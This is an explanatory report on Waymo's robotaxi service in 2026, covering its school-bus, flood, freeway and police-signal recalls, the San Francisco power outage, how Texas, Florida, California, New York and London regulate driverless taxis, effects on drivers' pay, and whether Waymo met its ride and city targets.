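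Koopman also argues that a person who committed dozens of these violations would probably have lost their license. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo. With 100 cars, 19 violations in three months works out to one every 87,000 miles, a distance an ordinary driver covers in about seven years.

The better reason to treat the violations as a defect is that the cars share their software. If a bad rule makes one Waymo pass a stopped school bus, every car with that rule will do the same in the same situation until Waymo changes the software. One person passing a bus is little evidence of what the next driver will do, and tickets seem to work on people. According to Koopman, only about 2 percent of drivers caught by Austin's cameras pass a stopped bus again.

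Tickets are also a weak deterrent for a company this large. The 25 tickets, at $300 each, came to $7,500, and Waymo paid them all on time. But failing to answer NHTSA's letter could cost it up to $139 million.

Waymo seems to have accepted part of this argument. Before meeting on the recall, its safety board looked at how often human drivers pass stopped school buses, and it still decided to recall the cars.

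A reader of Koopman's article objected that most people commit several traffic violations a day, and asked whether it would be worth accepting cars that do worse in a few rare situations if they prevent many deaths and injuries overall. That is a good argument against taking the cars off the road altogether. It also counts against the district's demand that Waymo stop running for eight hours a day, since some of its riders would have taken human-driven cars instead, and Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than people do.

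But Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars when school buses were running, or used the apps that track the buses to keep its cars away from them, as Koopman suggested. Either would have protected the students while Waymo worked on the software, without stopping most of the service. As far as is publicly known, Waymo did neither.

NHTSA aims to finish the recall query in early July 2027. The NTSB opened its own investigation, HWY26FH007, in January 2026 and still lists it as ongoing. Koopman expected it to take one to two years. The NTSB intends to issue safety recommendations when the investigation ends. Because it can address them to anyone, they could cover how other robotaxi companies train their remote staff as well as what Waymo should change.

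## What other failures appeared as the fleet grew in 2026?

After the school-bus recall of December 2025, Waymo filed four more recalls in 2026: one over flooded roads, two over closed freeway lanes, and one over police officers directing traffic. Its cars had also blocked streets during a power cut in San Francisco shortly before the year began. The closed lanes are the most worrying of these problems, because cars kept driving into them after Waymo had tried three times to prevent it.

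### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, and Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Many were waiting for a remote agent to confirm that they could cross an intersection where the signals were out.

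Waymo eventually paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in groups. It resumed service on the afternoon of December 21, according to *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (Friedman, 2025).

Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had added the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment. The requests had worked in smaller outages, but Waymo had not adapted them to the size of its fleet.

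One stuck car is a small problem, because traffic can go around it while an agent responds. Waymo can serve thousands of cars with a few dozen agents only because the cars usually need help at different times. In a power cut, many of them need the same help at once. If 25 requests arrive each minute and agents can answer only 20, 150 will be waiting after half an hour, and a new request will wait more than seven minutes.

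Stanford CIS pointed out that some of the stuck robotaxis in pictures from that day were blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, someone may have to move particular cars first, or several together, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately. For example, the third car in a line can't move while the first is still waiting, even if remote assistance tells it that the intersection is clear.

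An overall shortage of agents may not explain the backlog. If each of the roughly 7,000 dark signals the cars crossed that day had needed a 30-second answer, ten agents could have handled them all within six hours, and Waymo had about 70 on duty two months later. Probably the requests came in bunches, or too few agents were certified to answer that type of question. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. That could have delayed the answers.

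Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That is mostly right, although Waymo's engineers had also designed the cars to request remote assistance. Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser, said the outage showed the need to regulate how companies use such assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

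Waymo now sends its cars information about outages, which should help in another power cut, but an earthquake could also damage roads and cut the cars' connection. Axios warned that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could then get in the way of emergency vehicles.

### Floodwater in San Antonio and Atlanta

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a 40-mph road in San Antonio. The software detected that the water might be too deep, but the car only slowed down and kept going. The flood swept it away, and nobody was hurt, according to The Washington Times (2026).

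Waymo decided on a recall four days later. It covered 3,791 cars with the fifth- or sixth-generation system, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Because of the defect, a car on a faster road might slow for floodwater without stopping. Waymo did not explain why its software allowed this. One possible reason is that stopping on a fast road is also risky, because the driver behind may not expect it.

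On the day of the incident, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. These limits make a car less likely to encounter deep water, but they don't change how it responds if it does. Waymo was still developing the permanent fix when it filed the recall in May, and NHTSA asked the company to describe the fix in an amended report.

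The limits failed within about a month. Waymo suspended its Atlanta service after a car stopped in floodwater there, according to *Why Waymo is pausing freeway rides across US* (The Independent, 2026). *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the company also paused service in Dallas and Houston during severe weather. Pausing service across a whole city is crude, but it is safer than relying on a map to predict which streets will flood.

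### Why Waymo left the freeways in May

The freeway problem began in Phoenix, where one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them.

On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed this to software that sometimes failed to recognize the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. For example, a car might go through a gap in the cones to get away from a truck.

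Elliot Slade, who was probably riding in one of those cars, wrote the next day that the car "blasted through cones," swerved around huge trucks and "sped away from the cops." According to SFist (2026), Slade also posted a video showing that a remote operator had taken over before this began. That would contradict Waymo's account that remote agents advise the car but don't drive it. Slade may instead have seen a notice that an agent was helping. In the recall report, Waymo attributed the seven entries to its software.

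Waymo responded that its cars safely pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, the 13 entries between April 11 and May 18 would be about one for every 29,000 passes. But the daily figure appears to include city streets, so the failure rate on freeways was probably higher. A car traveling at freeway speed in a closed lane could kill a worker.

On May 21, Waymo suspended freeway rides nationwide. It filed the recall on June 17, covering 3,871 fifth-generation cars. By June 29, it had installed new software on all the cars capable of driverless operation. The update was meant to help the cars recognize construction zones better, give the zones more priority over other hazards, and slow down if they might be in one. Waymo also gave remote agents more ways to help a car that had already driven into a zone.

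Some cars returned to the freeways on June 25, before the whole fleet had the update. According to Hubbard, public rides followed at the end of July, and access returned gradually. Rides in California dipped during the pause.

### Why the cars had to leave again

The new software did not solve the problem. Waymo recorded eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On November 6, it updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three more cars drove into freeway lanes closed with cones.

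California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. It called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety," according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The department cited an incident in which three cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. It also cited a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco that appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers slow all the traffic behind them. That car drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way, Rivers reported.

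News reports disagree about when the Burlingame incident happened, which matters for judging the November update. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates it to November 5, the day before the update. KQED's November 17 report places it in the previous week, which fits the three November 9 entries in Waymo's recall filing. The later date is more likely, so the cars probably entered the closure after the update.

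Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every market, except for tests with safety drivers. On November 19 it filed another recall, and the only remedy it had was to keep the cars off freeways. The recall covered 4,488 cars across both generations of the system, apparently its entire fleet.

| What Waymo did | Date in 2026 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted freeway driving and improved its handling of closures | From April 20 | Seven cars entered closed lanes on May 18 |
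| Suspended freeway rides and installed new software | May 21 to June 29 | Eight incidents from October 1 to November 6 |
| Updated the software again | November 6 | Three cars entered closed lanes on November 9 |
| Took all driverless cars off freeways | November | Still off freeways in early December |

The cars may have made different mistakes, since they missed signs on a ramp in Phoenix and drove between cones in the Bay Area. Each update could therefore have corrected one fault and left another. But Waymo's description of the November episodes as "largely isolated incidents," which Potter quotes, is hard to accept after 24 entries in seven months, especially since construction closures are routine on freeways.

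Fifteen of those entries happened on three days, in groups of five, seven and three cars. Shared software helps explain this, since if one Waymo mishandles a closure, the next is likely to do the same. Shared software also means that when one car drives into a closed lane, Waymo could immediately reroute all the others.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents in the fall. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lets them back on freeways. It has not set a date.

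### Ambulances, fire engines and police

Waymo was already under pressure by then over interference with emergency vehicles. On July 8, the head of NHTSA told self-driving companies to quickly address a "clear pattern" of such interference, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Newsradio WOOD's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026) reported that the agency wanted changes by the end of the month.

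Waymo does not appear to have published a reply. Its June freeway update, which came before the warning, also improved how cars respond to emergency vehicles when they may be in a construction zone. By December 2025, Waymo had trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars. But the incident on Interstate 280 came more than three months after NHTSA's deadline, so Waymo had not solved the whole problem.

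Under rules California's DMV approved on April 28, autonomous vehicle companies must answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also electronically order a company's cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

These rules should help when one car is blocking a fire engine or a fleet is heading toward a fire. They would help less in another power cut like San Francisco's, because a car with stopped traffic in front and behind can't obey an order to leave within two minutes.

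Waymo's other November recall concerned officers directing traffic by hand. One of its cars had followed an officer's directions but was in a collision after something temporarily blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers described the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

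The car probably started moving again because it could no longer see the signal. That would resemble the school-bus defect, in which cars stopped correctly but left too soon. A human driver knows an order to stop still applies when a truck passes in front of the officer. Waymo finished installing a fix on November 6, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall.

### Did failures grow with the fleet?

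In August 2026, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* linked the failures to the company's expansion. It described cars that kept encountering unexpected situations for which they had "no script."

A larger fleet would have more failures even if no car drove any worse. If something goes wrong once every 10 million miles and each car drives 190 miles a day, the 3,000 cars Waymo had in February would encounter it about every 18 days, and the 4,488 cars in the November recall about every 12 days. Growth has made the cars less reliable only if failures increased faster than miles driven.

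| | Earlier period | Later period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles in California | 28.2 million, April to June | 33.3 million, July to September | Up 18% |
| Stops with remote help in California | About 137,000 | 161,824 | Up about 18% |
| Collisions in California | 291 | 201 | Down 31% |
| Cars in the freeway recalls | 3,871 | 4,488 | Up 16% |
| Entries into closed freeway lanes | 13 in the 38 days to May 18 | 11 in the 40 days to November 9 | Down 15% |

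The California counts show no drop in reliability per mile, although Hubbard also found more complaints in the same data.

The freeway figures are less useful because Waymo does not publish its freeway mileage, and its cars may have driven much less on freeways in the fall than in the spring. So many entries happened on the same few days that one fewer badly marked closure could also have changed the totals considerably. It is even harder to tell whether interference with emergency vehicles became more common per mile, because no comparable counts are public.

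Recalls are a poor substitute for such counts. The flood recall followed an incident with one car on one road, while the June freeway recall followed 13 entries. Waymo also decides when most problems are serious enough to recall, so recalls could increase because the company became more willing to file them, even if the cars drove no differently.

The Star's description of cars without a script fits only some of the failures. An officer disappearing behind an obstruction while signaling may have been new to the software. But the cars had instructions for dark traffic lights, and the car in San Antonio detected the flood before driving into it. Those failures came from bad rules, which engineers could have found by asking what would happen if the whole city lost power or the water was deep.

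As the fleet grows, its cars will keep encountering rare situations, and Waymo can often correct the software after the first case. Faults that return after a fix are a stronger reason to slow the expansion, because every added car can repeat them. At the rate of October and early November, a fleet of 20,000 cars would drive into closed freeway lanes about 49 times in 40 days, if its cars used freeways as much as those in the current fleet did.

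## Who decides where Waymo may operate, and what has held up London and New York?

In Texas and Florida the state decides, and cities have almost no say. California requires approval from two state agencies. New York does not allow driverless taxis, and in February 2026 its governor withdrew a proposal to permit them outside New York City. In London, two national agencies and the city's transport authority must all agree. As far as is publicly known, none had agreed by early December.

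| Place | Who decides | What local government can do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | State Department of Motor Vehicles | Enforce ordinary traffic law | Open in four cities |
| Florida | State legislature, by statute | Very little | Open in Miami, Orlando and Tampa |
| California | Two state agencies | Object, without a veto | Open, but barred from freeways |
| New York City | State legislature | Permit tests with a person at the wheel | No driverless service |
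| London | Two national agencies and Transport for London | Refuse consent | No driverless service |

### Texas and Florida

Waymo did not yet need a state permit to run cars without drivers when it opened in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio in February 2026. Texas began requiring one on May 28, when it started enforcing the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025). Waymo had 577 cars registered in the state that day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026).

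The Texas permit is easy to get. A company states in writing that its cars are registered and insured, meet federal standards, and can obey traffic law, record data, and stop safely if the system fails. It also gives the state police a plan that tells emergency crews how to deal with the cars. If the application is complete, the Department of Motor Vehicles must approve it. The permit has no fee and never expires, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

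Taking a permit away is harder. The department can suspend one immediately if a company fails to keep its paperwork up to date, but if the cars are dangerous, it must first give the company notice and a reasonable time to fix the problem. The company can then ask for a review and, after that, a hearing. If the hearing isn't held within 60 days, the company automatically gets its permit back.

California's DMV, by contrast, barred Waymo from freeways within days of the closed-lane incidents in November.

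The department in Texas also says it is unlikely to act unless a car's driving has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. A robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus might meet that standard, but officials would have to decide that an injury was likely, not just possible. Texas cities can't set a stricter standard, because the law bars them from regulating how automated cars operate. Local police can still write tickets, so Austin's school district could fine Waymo but couldn't make it stop driving during school bus hours.

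The earlier law already denied cities this power, and it also stopped state agencies from regulating automated cars. The 2025 law still denies cities this power but lifts most of the restriction on state agencies, which gives the state more control over Waymo.

Florida has had a similar arrangement since 2019. Under section 316.85 of its statutes, a fully autonomous vehicle does not need a licensed human operator, and local governments may not impose taxes, fees or other requirements on such vehicles.

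### Why California's approval took nine months

Two agencies regulate Waymo in California. The DMV decides whether the cars are safe enough for public roads and where they may drive. The CPUC then decides whether the company may charge passengers, based mainly on its plan for keeping them safe. The plan includes how riders find the right car, how they reach a person for help, and what happens if hostile people surround the car.

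On August 14, 2026, the CPUC approved Waymo's largest expansion in California, along with its use of the Ojai vehicle. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026), the decision letter, shows that the DMV had approved both changes on November 21, 2025. Waymo took more than two months to apply to the CPUC, which then took much longer to decide than it had on the previous two expansions.

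| Area covered | Applied to the CPUC | Approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | December 12, 2022 | August 10, 2023 | 241 |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 42 |
| San José and more of the Peninsula | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 54 |
| Additional parts of Northern and Southern California | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | 198 |

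Three months into the latest review, CPUC staff asked Waymo how it keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and how it protects riders during major disruptions. Waymo replied in two weeks, and approval took another three months. In California, account holders must still be at least 18, so the teen accounts Waymo offers in Nashville and Orlando are not available there.

The approval brought Waymo's permitted territory to 18 counties, including areas around Sacramento and San Diego. Waymo said it would expand gradually, according to KTVU's *Waymo receives approval to expand services across the Bay Area, California*. But it invited its first public riders in San Diego only 18 days after the approval, so the permit was probably the last thing it was waiting for there.

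The San Diego Metropolitan Transit System, which runs buses and trolleys and regulates taxis, had tried to stop it. The agency warned that stalled Waymos could block its trolley tracks, as they had blocked streets during San Francisco's power cut. It also argued that Waymo would hurt the taxi trade and that cities should have a say. The agency's taxi committee filed a separate protest about jobs.

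CPUC staff rejected both protests without deciding whether the concerns were justified. They wrote that road safety was the DMV's responsibility, and that taxi competition and local control belonged in a separate proceeding on robotaxi policy. Waymo had pointed out that the commission had already refused to give cities a veto because it did not want rules to vary from place to place.

This division of labor makes it hard for a local agency to get an answer about problems like blocked trolley tracks. The staff's question about disruptions was partly about the same issue, although Huneycutt's letter does not say that the protest prompted the question.

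### New York's withdrawn proposal

New York's traffic law requires a driver to keep at least one hand on the wheel. In 2025, Waymo received its first permit to test in New York City, but with a trained specialist behind the wheel, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Governor Hochul Pulls Robotaxi Expansion Proposal* (2026).

In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul's budget proposal included a change that would have let companies apply to run pilot services without a person in the car, Bloomberg reported in TTNews' *New York Pulls Robotaxi Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion*. According to Newsday, companies would have had to show community support and could have accepted paying customers only after a year.

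Hochul withdrew the proposal on February 19. Her spokesperson said that, after conversations with legislators and others, "the support was not there." The Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber supports, had opposed the proposal and backed a bill to ban robotaxis statewide. Labor unions and street safety advocates were also skeptical, Streetsblog reported.

The withdrawal was a smaller loss for Waymo than some headlines implied, because the proposal excluded New York City, the state's biggest taxi market. Even if the legislature had passed it in the spring, nobody could have paid for a driverless ride before 2027. The proposal's main value to Waymo was probably political, since a successful pilot in a smaller city could have made it easier to persuade legislators to allow the service in New York City.

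Waymo said it was disappointed and would keep pushing for legislation. New York does not appear to have passed a law allowing driverless taxi service since then.

### London's three approvals

Waymo announced in October 2025 that it would bring driverless rides to London. It planned a passenger pilot for April 2026 and commercial service for September (Popa, 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city*). Waymo had not started a driverless service there by either date.

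The company needs three approvals, which the British government describes in its guidance for local authorities, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026).

First, the Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves new types of vehicle for sale, must be satisfied that the car can drive itself safely and legally. It then lists the car, probably with limits on where or in what weather it may drive itself.

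Second, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) assesses the company's application for a permit to carry passengers. It consults the police, other emergency services and the authorities responsible for the affected roads, but none of them has a veto.

Third, Transport for London (TfL), the mayor's transport authority, must consent because the service resembles a taxi or private hire service. The DVSA asks for this consent once it is ready to proceed with the application, and TfL then has six weeks to answer. If TfL doesn't reply, or refuses without giving written reasons, that counts as consent. If it refuses with written reasons, the DVSA cannot grant the permit and the application ends. TfL can't make its consent conditional at that stage, so the company has to negotiate any changes beforehand.

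The national agencies judge whether the car drives safely, so TfL does not need to. It can consider how many cars the company would use, where they would wait between rides, and whether the service fits the mayor's transport strategy.

TfL normally licenses taxis itself, so the London Assembly's transport committee asked the government why TfL's role was limited to giving consent this time. Connick (2026) replied for the Department for Transport in *Automated passenger services permitting in London* that the existing categories don't suit cars without drivers. For example, renting a car is hard to distinguish from hiring one with a driver if the rental car can drive itself to your destination. He also wrote that a national system would apply the same safety standards everywhere, and that the government had no plans to change it.

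### Who is holding up London?

Anonymous industry sources told the *Financial Times* that services had missed their target dates because TfL refused to produce the guidelines companies needed (Kersley, 2026, *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*). In July, TfL's director of strategy, Christina Calderato, said, "I do not think we are in a rush to get the guidelines out." In October TfL still had not given a date for publishing them.

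But TfL's consent comes last, and no company had completed the first stage in London by early September. The national government had promised robotaxis in the capital by spring 2026, but companies could not apply for a permit until May 15. That was too late for Waymo's April pilot, and its September launch would have left about three and a half months to get all three approvals.

The missing guidelines could still cause delays. TfL can only approve or refuse, and a refusal ends the application, so a company has good reason not to apply until it knows what TfL wants. But once the DVSA asks for consent, TfL must by law decide within six weeks, with or without the guidelines.

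The cars themselves may not have been ready. In *London is the big test for driverless cars* (Wolmar, 2026), Christian Wolmar, a transport writer and longtime skeptic of driverless cars, describes overtaking a test car that was stuck in a one-way street because it could not determine whether a car being parked was in its way. He does not name the company. Kersley, who interviewed TfL insiders and the companies, concluded that technical limits and infighting at TfL were both among the causes of the delay.

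Anyone can test automated cars without passengers on British roads if a person, in the car or elsewhere, is ready and able to take control. TfL has no power to stop these tests. Waymo's remote agents don't take control of its cars, so until the company has at least some of the approvals, it probably can't test empty cars in London as it does before opening an American city.

According to Wolmar, all the test cars in London still had safety drivers in mid-October. There was no public sign of a driverless permit by early December. The government plans to replace the pilot scheme with a full set of rules in the second half of 2027.

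### Why Uber and Wayve could start

Uber and Wayve, a British self-driving company, began carrying paying passengers in London on September 3, 2026. They didn't need the three approvals because every car has a licensed driver in the driver's seat. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that TfL licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, the British legal category for pre-booked cars such as Uber's. The driver must be ready to intervene and remains legally responsible even while the software is driving.

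TfL approved up to 15 of these cars for a year. The service started with 12, on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers.

Waymo could presumably have applied for the same licenses, and supervised rides would have kept it roughly on schedule. But it would have had to pay a driver for every car, and its rivals have gained little by going first. Uber and Wayve still need the driverless approvals, and Uber's head of autonomous mobility said "that process is still playing out," according to BNN Bloomberg's *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026). China's Baidu is also preparing a London service.

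### Should London have more control?

In October, the London Assembly's transport committee recommended that the government let TfL issue and withdraw robotaxi permits itself and limit the size of fleets once the full rules arrive in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, also wants more power over robotaxis. Charles Wright, a journalist who covers London government, found the committee's case persuasive in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout* (Wright, 2026).

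Until then, the committee wants TfL's guidelines to require clear plans for sharing data, serving disabled people, protecting passengers and dealing with emergency services. The London Assembly report says the cars on trial can't carry wheelchairs and that nobody would be there to help older or disabled passengers get in. The committee also heard no convincing plan for helping a passenger who is assaulted or falls ill.

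A limit on fleet size is the most consequential of these proposals. TfL can already refuse an application because it involves too many cars, but it considers each one separately. Five companies could each propose a reasonable number and together add thousands of cars to already congested streets. This is a realistic concern because Waymo's cars in California drive nearly half their miles with nobody in them.

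The companies' best argument against delay is that, if their cars crash less often than human drivers, each month of waiting leads to injuries the cars could have prevented. Mothers Against Drunk Driving and several organizations for blind people supported Waymo's expansion in California, partly for safety and partly because a blind person can use a robotaxi alone.

However, delaying a small pilot does little harm. Suppose Waymo ran 100 cars in London, each driving 190 miles a day, with the same share of empty miles as in California. At the American crash rates Waymo uses, they would prevent about nine injury crashes a year if every passenger would otherwise have gone by car. The true number would probably be smaller, because British roads are already safer and some passengers would have taken the bus. The argument against delay is much stronger for a fleet of thousands, but London could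 not responsibly start with that many cars.

Heidi Alexander, the transport secretary, said driverless cars would create 38,000 jobs by the middle of the next decade. Wolmar objected that she had not explained how, when thousands of drivers would surely lose their jobs.

In a June 2026 YouGov survey of 1,053 London residents, 42 percent opposed the introduction of robotaxis (London Assembly, 2026). In early December, the Assembly called for research into using the technology for public transport instead, which went further than asking for stricter permits (*Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology*, 2026).

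### Tokyo and Germany

Tokyo was the other foreign capital Waymo named for 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback* (2026). Japan has allowed Level 4 services since April 2023, with permission from the public safety commission of each prefecture where they operate. Waymo has been working in Tokyo but has not announced driverless rides for the public there.

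Germany is at an earlier stage. In August 2026 Waymo announced plans to launch there and said it would start mapping streets and testing with specialists at the wheel within weeks, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). German law has allowed Level 4 cars in approved areas since 2021. A federal agency approves the vehicle, and state authorities approve the area.

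### Are robotaxis lowering drivers' pay?

Professional drivers have opposed Waymo in most of these places, but their influence depends on who decides. In New York they could lobby legislators, who did not support the governor's proposal. In California the CPUC's staff had no authority to consider taxi jobs when they reviewed Waymo's application. In London, TfL has wide discretion in giving its consent. Mayor Khan has said that innovation "must not be at the expense of jobs and livelihoods," TaxiPoint reported. The Assembly's committee wants funding and a "fair transition" for private hire drivers. The GMB union has also campaigned for these drivers (GMB London, *TfL urged to ensure London drivers are 'not left behind'*).

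The most specific complaint comes from the Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union, which says its members have had lower pay, longer waits and fewer fares since Waymo arrived in June 2025, according to *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026). Liza Ramsey, who spoke for the union, acknowledged that it had collected no hard data. She relied on drivers' complaints and screenshots of earnings they had shared in a group chat.

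Screenshots are weak evidence, because drivers are more likely to post them after a bad week. Pay could also have fallen because more people started driving, or because Uber and Lyft kept more of each fare. To separate these causes, someone would have to compare earnings before and after June 2025, inside and outside Waymo's service area. Uber and Lyft have the data to do this, but the union does not.

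The claim is plausible, though. Waymo's riders in Atlanta are Uber customers, so human drivers would otherwise have given most of the rides that robotaxis give. The exceptions are rides for people who ordered an Uber only because they might get a Waymo.

Waymo's cars had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta by late August 2026. At about eight miles per ride, that comes to 675,000 rides, or nearly 1,600 a day. If a full-time driver gives 15 rides a day, Waymo was giving as many rides as roughly 105 drivers. That is probably too few to lower drivers' pay noticeably across the metropolitan area, which has thousands of drivers. But the robotaxis work only in part of the area, so drivers who depend on those neighborhoods could have lost a meaningful share of their fares. If the fleet grew over the period, the daily average also understates how many rides Waymo was giving by August.

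The 12 supervised cars in London are too few to noticeably change the earnings of the city's 45,000 drivers, but drivers worry about what will happen if the trials succeed.

The Atlanta union has asked for a fee of 50 cents to a dollar on each robotaxi ride, to pay for retraining drivers, and for a ban on robotaxi pickups at the airport. At 1,600 rides a day, the fee would raise about $290,000 to $580,000 a year. That would retrain few people, but the fee would take 20 to 40 percent of the estimated $2.50 profit on a ride in a Jaguar unless Waymo or Uber passed it on to passengers. A city in Texas or Florida probably could not impose such a fee.

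## Has Waymo reached its targets for 2026?

Waymo will almost certainly miss its target of one million rides a week by the end of 2026. In mid-November it was providing "over half a million" a week. It had opened 15 US markets by then, so it had not reached 20 cities either. However, it had promised less about cities than many people assumed.

### What exactly did Waymo promise?

Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, gave both targets in the company's February 24 announcement of the four launches. She said Waymo was on track for "over one million rides per week by the end of this year" and that the four cities were critical to its plans "as we lay groundwork for service in 20+ cities."

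The first target has a number and a deadline. The second has a number but no date for carrying passengers, and laying groundwork can mean mapping streets or testing with safety drivers.

The funding announcement three weeks earlier had used similar wording, except that Waymo was "laying the groundwork" for over 20 *additional* cities, including London and Tokyo. Waymo had six markets then, so opening in all the additional cities would have brought its total to at least 27. Hong later paraphrased this as a plan to expand into more than 20 additional cities during 2026, which sounds much more like a promise to open in them.

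| Reading of the target | Needed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Service in more than 20 cities in total | At least 21 | 15 |
| Service in more than 20 additional cities | At least 21 new ones | 9 since the round |
| Groundwork in more than 20 additional cities | At least 21 | Probably reached |

The last row is based on Waymo's own list, which had 15 more American cities marked "up next" at the end of October, Hong reported. Adding the nine cities Waymo had opened since the funding round makes 24, not counting London and Tokyo. Digital Journal reported plans for mapping and supervised tests in Germany, where Waymo also had no service.

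Waymo can fairly say that it met its stated target, but the target was easy because preparations in several of those cities were already well advanced. When Waymo announced the round, it had been testing in Nashville for almost a year and was three weeks from opening in the four February cities.

### The cities Waymo opened

| Date in 2026 | First public rides | US markets |
|---|---|---|
| January 22 | Miami | 6 |
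| February 24 | Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Orlando | 10 |
| April | Nashville | 11 |
| September 1 | Denver, San Diego, Tampa | 14 |
| Mid-September | Las Vegas | 15 |

After launching in Nashville, Waymo opened no new cities for nearly five months, then opened four in about two weeks. As in February, it admitted riders gradually, after tens of thousands of people had signed up in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

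Waymo does not appear to have opened a 16th market since. It would have to open six in less than four weeks to have more than 20 by New Year's Eve. London can be one of them only if three public bodies approve in that time.

Waymo spent the fall expanding in its existing markets. It announced nearly 250 more square miles on October 27, and Lambert described where they were. In Los Angeles the service area now runs down the coast through Manhattan Beach and Redondo Beach to Torrance, and in San Diego it reaches north to La Jolla. Orlando gained 53 square miles and Nashville about 20, which leaves roughly 175 for the three California markets.

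### Why did sources count 13, 14 or 15 cities?

On September 1, Waymo counted 14 cities, which matches the launches above. Other counts from around that time differ for several reasons.

The Star already counted 15 markets in mid-August, when only 11 were open to the public. It may have included the four cities that opened in September, since Waymo would have been running cars there before it took passengers. Herger's September 1 post gave three totals: 13 metropolitan areas in the opening sentence, 14 rows in the table, and "actually 15" if San José is counted separately from San Francisco. The 13 looks like a mistake.

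After Las Vegas opened, the correct count by Waymo's usual method was 15, which both Potter and Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) used in November. That same week, Aguilar Prieto counted 13 operating areas. Leaving out Austin and Atlanta, where riders book through Uber, would give 13, but Aguilar Prieto's article lists Austin among the areas with freeway service. The figure of 13 may combine neighboring markets or may have been out of date.

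None of these differences reflects a city opening or closing. Waymo added four places between August and November, even though the count fell from 15 to 13.

### How big are the fleet and the service area?

Bloomberg's figures for September 1, which Herger reproduces, show how unevenly Waymo has spread its cars.

| Market | Cars | Service area in square miles |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | Over 1,200 | Over 330 |
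| Los Angeles | Over 900 | Over 120 |
| Phoenix | Over 500 | 350 |
| Austin, Atlanta and Miami | Over 700 | Over 350 |
| The eight opened from February 24 to September 1 | About 500 | About 440 |
| Total | At least 3,800 | About 1,590 |

The eight newer markets had more than a quarter of the area and about an eighth of the cars. October's expansion brought the total area to roughly 1,840 square miles, not counting Las Vegas.

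Waymo's fleet grew by about 50 percent between February and November, from about 3,000 cars to 4,488, going by the number it recalled in November. Recall filings are a good source for fleet size because a company has to tell the regulator how many vehicles are affected, although some of those cars may be in the workshop or not yet carrying riders.

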